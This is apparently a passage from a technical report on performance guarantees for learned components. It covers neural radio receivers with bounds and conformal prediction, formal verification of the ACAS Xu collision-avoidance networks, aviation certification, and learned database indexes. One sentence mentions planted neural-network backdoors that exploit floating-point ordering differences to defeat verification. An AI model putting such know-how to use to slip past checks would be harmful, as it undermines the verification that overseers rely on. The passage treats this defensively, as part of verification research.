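Here m is the number of training codewords, n the code length, d the number of parity equations per bit, T the number of decoding rounds, w the largest weight and b the largest soft bit. The proof assumes that the training codewords are independent samples from one fixed distribution, and that the codewords in use come from the same distribution.

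Adiga and colleagues plot a case with n = 100, d = 10, T = 10 and a million training codewords. If w is 1 and b is 10, the bound is about 50, which excludes nothing because a bit error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 40 trillion codewords, or some 3,000 years of uplink traffic at 400 blocks per second.

The bound is still useful for predicting trends. In experiments with up to 10,000 training codewords, the measured gap shrank with more data and grew with the number of rounds and the code length, as predicted.

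The second term is the margin engineers would get by testing a finished decoder on m fresh codewords. For a million codewords and 95% confidence, it is 0.0012, about 40,000 times tighter than the full bound. The third term arises from judging a decoder by the same data that trained it, so an operator who can set aside test data has no reason to accept it.

### A moved wall and a new phone

Suppose a shop puts up a metal partition after engineers have calibrated a receiver, and the partition adds a strong late echo. An LMMSE filter now uses the wrong covariance, but engineers can calculate the extra channel estimation error by entering the new echo into the penalty formula, without running the receiver.

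For a neural receiver with conformal sets, June's samples and July's signals are not exchangeable, so the coverage guarantee no longer holds, and its derivation doesn't show how much coverage is lost. Part of the guarantee still holds if only some of the traffic has changed. If 20% of July's symbols come from phones behind the partition and the rest are unchanged, coverage is between 72% and 92%. If the partition affects every phone, coverage could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The generalisation bound and the convergence argument of Hu and colleagues also fail because both assume that training data and future data have the same distribution.

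In the mismatch test of Hu and colleagues, described earlier, the LMMSE formula predicted the network's error when the training channels varied more widely than the real ones, but not when they varied less. An operator would have to know which of these cases applies to the partition, which is much harder to tell for a mixture of echoes, speeds and hardware faults than for a single channel power.

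If a new phone model's amplifier distorts the signal, the penalty formula fails too, and neither receiver has a calculated figure.

Recalibrating often enough avoids the problem. In the demodulation test, Cohen and colleagues drew a new phase and new hardware faults for every trial and calibrated on symbols from that same trial. A base station that did this for each phone would adapt to both the partition and the new amplifier. But 5G pilots are poor calibration samples, because they are normally QPSK symbols whatever constellation the data uses, and they can carry more power. The base station could instead calibrate on data from blocks that passed the CRC, but this leaves out the hardest blocks, so the threshold comes out too low and the prediction sets miss the true symbol more often than intended.

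### Adaptive versions

Online conformal prediction drops exchangeability altogether. Cohen and colleagues tested a version that predicts a range for the next measurement of signal strength and corrects its width after each one:

θ ← θ + γ·(miss − 0.1)

Here "miss" is 1 if the measurement fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and a larger θ gives a wider range. With their step size, γ = 0.03, a miss raises θ by 0.027 and a hit lowers it by 0.003. The ratio is nine to one, as in the link adaptation loop that aims for a 10% block error rate.

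The guarantee needs no assumption about how the data arise. Summing the updates shows that the miss rate after N predictions differs from 10% by exactly the net change in θ divided by 0.03·N. If that net change is at most 3, the miss rate over 10,000 predictions is within 1 percentage point of the target, however the walls changed. On two sets of measured signals, the uncorrected ranges fell short of 90% coverage, while the corrected ranges converged to it and were only about 8% wider.

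This guarantee covers the long-run average, not any particular moment. A predictor that gave an unlimited range nine times out of ten and an empty range the tenth would satisfy it. Just after the partition goes up, the predictor may miss several times in a row. Later hits offset those misses in the average, but that doesn't help a phone that loses its connection in the meantime.

The method also needs the correct answer after each prediction. The receiver measures signal strength moments later, but it gets the correct data only from blocks that eventually decode. A phone with a failing link therefore supplies no corrections when they are most needed.

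After a lasting change, coverage returns to about 90% but the ranges stay wider, much as link adaptation restores the block error rate while throughput falls. An operator who monitored only coverage would see no lasting fault, so the base station should also report the width of its ranges.

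## Learned replacements for collision-avoidance tables and database indexes

The statistical guarantees in the previous section are averages, and most of them hold only while new signals resemble old ones. Engineers in two other fields have obtained stricter guarantees from learned components. Those working on aircraft collision avoidance compressed a large table of advice into small neural networks and proved properties of the networks over whole ranges of inputs. Database engineers built learned indexes with a strict limit on the work each lookup takes. A radio receiver shares only some of the features that made these guarantees possible.

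### A table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second, it advises the aircraft to carry on or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table. The table takes up more than 2 GB, which is a concern on certified aircraft hardware (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*).

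An early prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The designers trained a separate network for each combination of nine chosen times and the five possible pieces of previous advice, so each network takes only the other five quantities as inputs. Each network has 300 hidden units and outputs a score for each of the five possible pieces of advice. The lowest score indicates the best advice.

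*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) reports that such networks perform about as well as the table in simulation. But a simulation covers a finite number of encounters, and a network could give bad advice in an encounter that falls between two simulated ones.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues searched for inputs that violate a stated property. Each hidden unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the verifier fixes which of these each unit does, the network becomes linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can determine whether a violating input exists for that case. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ cases.

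Their algorithm, Reluplex, avoids most of them. It solves the linear constraints while letting some units temporarily break their rule, then repairs those units one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only at a unit it has already repaired several times. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

The table gives six of the ten properties they tested.

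| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "carry on" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises carrying on (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved for one network | 5.4 hours |
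| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer for one network | Not given |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the network repeats it or advises carrying on | Counterexample in one network | 11 hours |

The checks that finished, for all ten properties, took about ten days of computing. Later verifiers are much faster.

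The counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. A proof covers one set of weights, so they would then have to repeat the checks on the retrained network.

Another property failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. It required that "carry on" should never be the worst-scoring option when the intruder is distant and slow. The team later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The property was too strict, which shows that engineers can write a wrong specification even when they have a table to refer to.

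Katz and colleagues also placed two copies of a network side by side to prove that a small change in input could never cause a large change in output. This worked only on small networks. Proving that a retrained receiver behaves like the approved one would require the same construction, with the approved weights in one copy and the retrained weights in the other.

### Exact arithmetic and running software

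Reluplex itself calculates with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues limited the accumulated error but acknowledged that this does not guarantee a correct proof. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that the problem is practical by finding inputs that contradicted a verifier's verdict that a network was robust.

*No Soundness in the Real World* explains that using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not be enough, because the aircraft or base station would still run the network with rounding. The rounded result can depend on the order of the additions. In standard double precision, calculating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because the processor cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it down. Starting with the subtraction gives 1. A parallel processor may change the order from one run to the next. The planted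 backdoors described earlier exploited such differences. In an ordinary network, these differences matter mainly when an output is very close to its limit.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, avoid the problem by rounding the network's inputs to a grid before running it. The network is then equivalent to a table with a finite number of entries, so engineers can run it on every possible input. If they do this on the processor used in flight, with the same order of operations, they test the actual software. The method works for a network of any size because it doesn't depend on the network's internal structure.

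### Correct advice that still ends in a collision

Showing that two aircraft will not collide takes more than a proof about one piece of advice, because both aircraft keep moving and the advice changes every second. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) combined limits on neural networks' outputs with a model of the aircraft's motion. It proved that networks in simplified systems resembling ACAS Xu were safe as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within set bounds. With looser bounds, some encounters could become unsafe.

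Bak and Tran tried to prove the prototype networks safe over their full range of speeds. They started from every possible near-collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude, and worked backwards one second at a time to see whether a normal encounter could lead to one. They generously assumed that the intruder flew straight, the sensors were perfect and the aircraft followed advice instantly.

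The search usually found a collision within a minute, and the collisions also happened when Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding the inputs. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of an intruder behind it, and the networks turned it back into the intruder's path. Bak and Tran could prove safety only for the version with rounded inputs, and only for restricted speeds. The proof took about a minute with the aircraft fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. When they allowed any intruder speed, they proved safety only for aircraft speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 32 minutes. They found another collision with the aircraft flying at 964 feet per second.

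They also simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters, each batch the size used in earlier evaluations of the system. When the aircraft were at the same altitude throughout, each batch contained about 17 collisions. When they started at different altitudes and converged, the average was 0.07, so a test using one batch would have had a more than 90% chance of finding no collisions.

Bak and Tran tested only the networks, not the original table, so it is unclear how many of these collisions come from the compression. One seems to come from the system's design, which issues advice only when the intruder is within about 18 km. That was too late for a slow aircraft facing a fast one, and a network that copied the table perfectly would have the same fault.

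### Aviation guidance in 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed rules for machine learning but had not adopted them by September 2026. Its main guidance, Issue 02 of a concept paper from March 2024, sets objectives for systems that assist people or work alongside them, though EASA states in it that the document is not yet definitive guidance. EASA made its first formal proposal in November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act, and public comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments and that a second proposal would adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present.

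Aviation software is graded from level A, where a failure would be most serious, down through B, C and D. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, EASA will not accept machine learning at levels A and B at first, and a joint European and American standard, planned for mid-2026, covers only C and D. An airborne collision-avoidance network would probably be level A or B, so a decade of proofs about ACAS Xu would not yet be enough to get one approved.

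EASA also asks developers for a numerical bound on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. The decoder bound in the previous section was too loose to exclude any error rate, which shows how hard it is to derive a useful one.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual projects. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, on how to show that a small neural network for recommending cruising altitudes meets the rules. The network replaces an algorithm that takes much more computation, so engineers can compare the two, as with ACAS Xu. The function is at level D, and a pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The FAA's first approvals will cover only models that stay fixed after installation. Under a similar rule for base stations, each site-tuned receiver would need its own approval.

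### How a learned index keeps its worst-case bound

A database index finds where a record is stored. Suppose that a million records are in an array, sorted by a key such as a customer number. A binary search, which halves the remaining range at each step, takes up to 20 steps. Databases usually speed this up with a B-tree, which stores selected keys in a branching structure that leads to the right part of the array. Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, pointed out that a B-tree is itself a model that maps a key to a position, so a trained model could do the same job. Such an index works as follows:

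1. Train a model to predict a record's position from its key.
2. Run the model on every stored key and record its largest error. Suppose that it is 100 positions.
3. To look up a key, run the model and search the 201 positions around its prediction. This takes at most 8 steps.
4. Compare the key found there with the key wanted.

If the model's error is much larger for some range of keys, the database can use an ordinary B-tree for that range. The slowest lookup then takes no longer than a tree search plus the time to run the model.

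The database measured the error on exactly the keys that users can find, so the bound does not depend on how the model works inside or on any assumption about future data. A bad model makes the search longer, but the search still finds the record. If the key is not among the 201 positions, it is not in the database. An index can memorise its training data, whereas a receiver has to perform well on signals it has never received.

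Inserting data breaks this argument, because each new record shifts every later record by one position. After 1,000 insertions, an old record may be 1,000 positions past where it was when the database measured the error. A search of the original 201 positions could miss it and wrongly report it as missing.

The database can correct for this by extending the search by one position for each insertion. After 1,000 insertions, the search covers 1,201 positions and takes at most 11 steps. The database also has to run the model once on each new key to check that the error there is no larger. The bound still holds but gets worse, and after a million insertions the index would save almost nothing over a plain binary search.

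Some storage systems avoid the problem by never changing a sorted file after writing it. New records collect elsewhere until the system writes them into a new file, and it can then train a model for that file and measure the model's error. *Learned Indexes for a Google-scale Disk-based Database* (2020) and *Evaluating Learned Indexes in LSM-tree Systems* (2025) study learned indexes in such systems. Retraining is safe there because measuring the new error takes only one pass over the keys.

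The limits of learned indexes' speed advantage are clearer than those of their guarantee. *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (Marcus, Kipf and colleagues, 2020) compared three learned designs with well-tuned conventional ones on four real datasets. The learned designs could be faster when the data were read-only and stored in memory in a single dense array.

### Four questions for a neural receiver

| | Learned index | ACAS Xu networks | Neural receiver |
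|---|---|---|---|
| Can the system check an output cheaply? | Yes, by reading one key | Not in flight | Yes, but only for a whole block after decoding |
| Does a trusted reference exist? | Yes, the sorted records | Yes, the table | In simulation, and for blocks that decode |
| Can engineers enumerate the inputs? | Yes, every stored key | Yes, after rounding five inputs | The settings, but not the signals |
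| What does a failure cost? | A longer search | Possibly a collision | Usually a retransmission |

Checking a neural receiver's output is more like checking a learned index than a learned collision-avoidance system, because the CRC detects nearly every wrong block. But a failed index search can always be fixed by searching more positions, whereas after a failed CRC the base station can try a classical receiver, but the signal may be too poor for any receiver to decode.

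The CRC also can't show how much data a better receiver could have delivered, because it checks only whether the data are correct. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) suggests that software tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. By the same reasoning, a neural receiver might need little approval with regard to corrupted data, but an operator would still need evidence about capacity and coverage.

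The lack of a reference is a deeper problem that comes from the purpose of the replacement. The ACAS Xu networks and the learned index are meant to give the same answers as the originals with less memory or time, so any disagreement is a fault. Engineers usually want a neural receiver to outperform the classical one, so some disagreements are improvements. In Elnashar's benchmark, for example, the classical receiver was the one that was wrong at a Doppler shift of 500 Hz.

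A simulator records which bits the phone sent, but only for simulated channels. Engineers are better placed when a network imitates a good classical receiver that is too slow for service, as NVIDIA's design nearly does. They could then run the slow receiver offline on recorded signals and treat every extra block the network loses as a fault.

The biggest difference is the size of the input. The slot considered for certification earlier contains 7,168 real numbers. Even if each could take only two values, there would be more than 10²¹⁵⁷ possible slots. By comparison, Bak and Tran's 32-minute proof had to check 3.7 million cases. Engineers can still list the combinations of pilot pattern and constellation, and checking them would have caught the silent failure with three pilot symbols.

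They could also enumerate the inputs of a smaller learned part. A network that replaces only the demapper might take three numbers, two for the equalised point and one for the noise level. With 200 values for each, the grid has 8 million cases, and they could check the network's output in each case against the exact soft-bit formula for Gaussian noise. This is close to the ACAS Xu situation, and the receiver could have a guarantee for that one step. But a network that reproduces the formula gives up most of what it could gain by learning effects the formula leaves out, such as errors in the channel estimate.

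The receiver's main advantage is that its failures usually do little harm. Losing a block of ordinary data delays it by a few milliseconds, so an operator can accept statistical evidence that would be inadequate for collision avoidance. This applies only while failures are scattered. If the neural network fails on a particular pilot pattern, the retransmissions fail too, and the phone may lose its connection. If an operator used the same weights at 10,000 sites, changing the pilot setting across its network could cause that failure at all of them at once.
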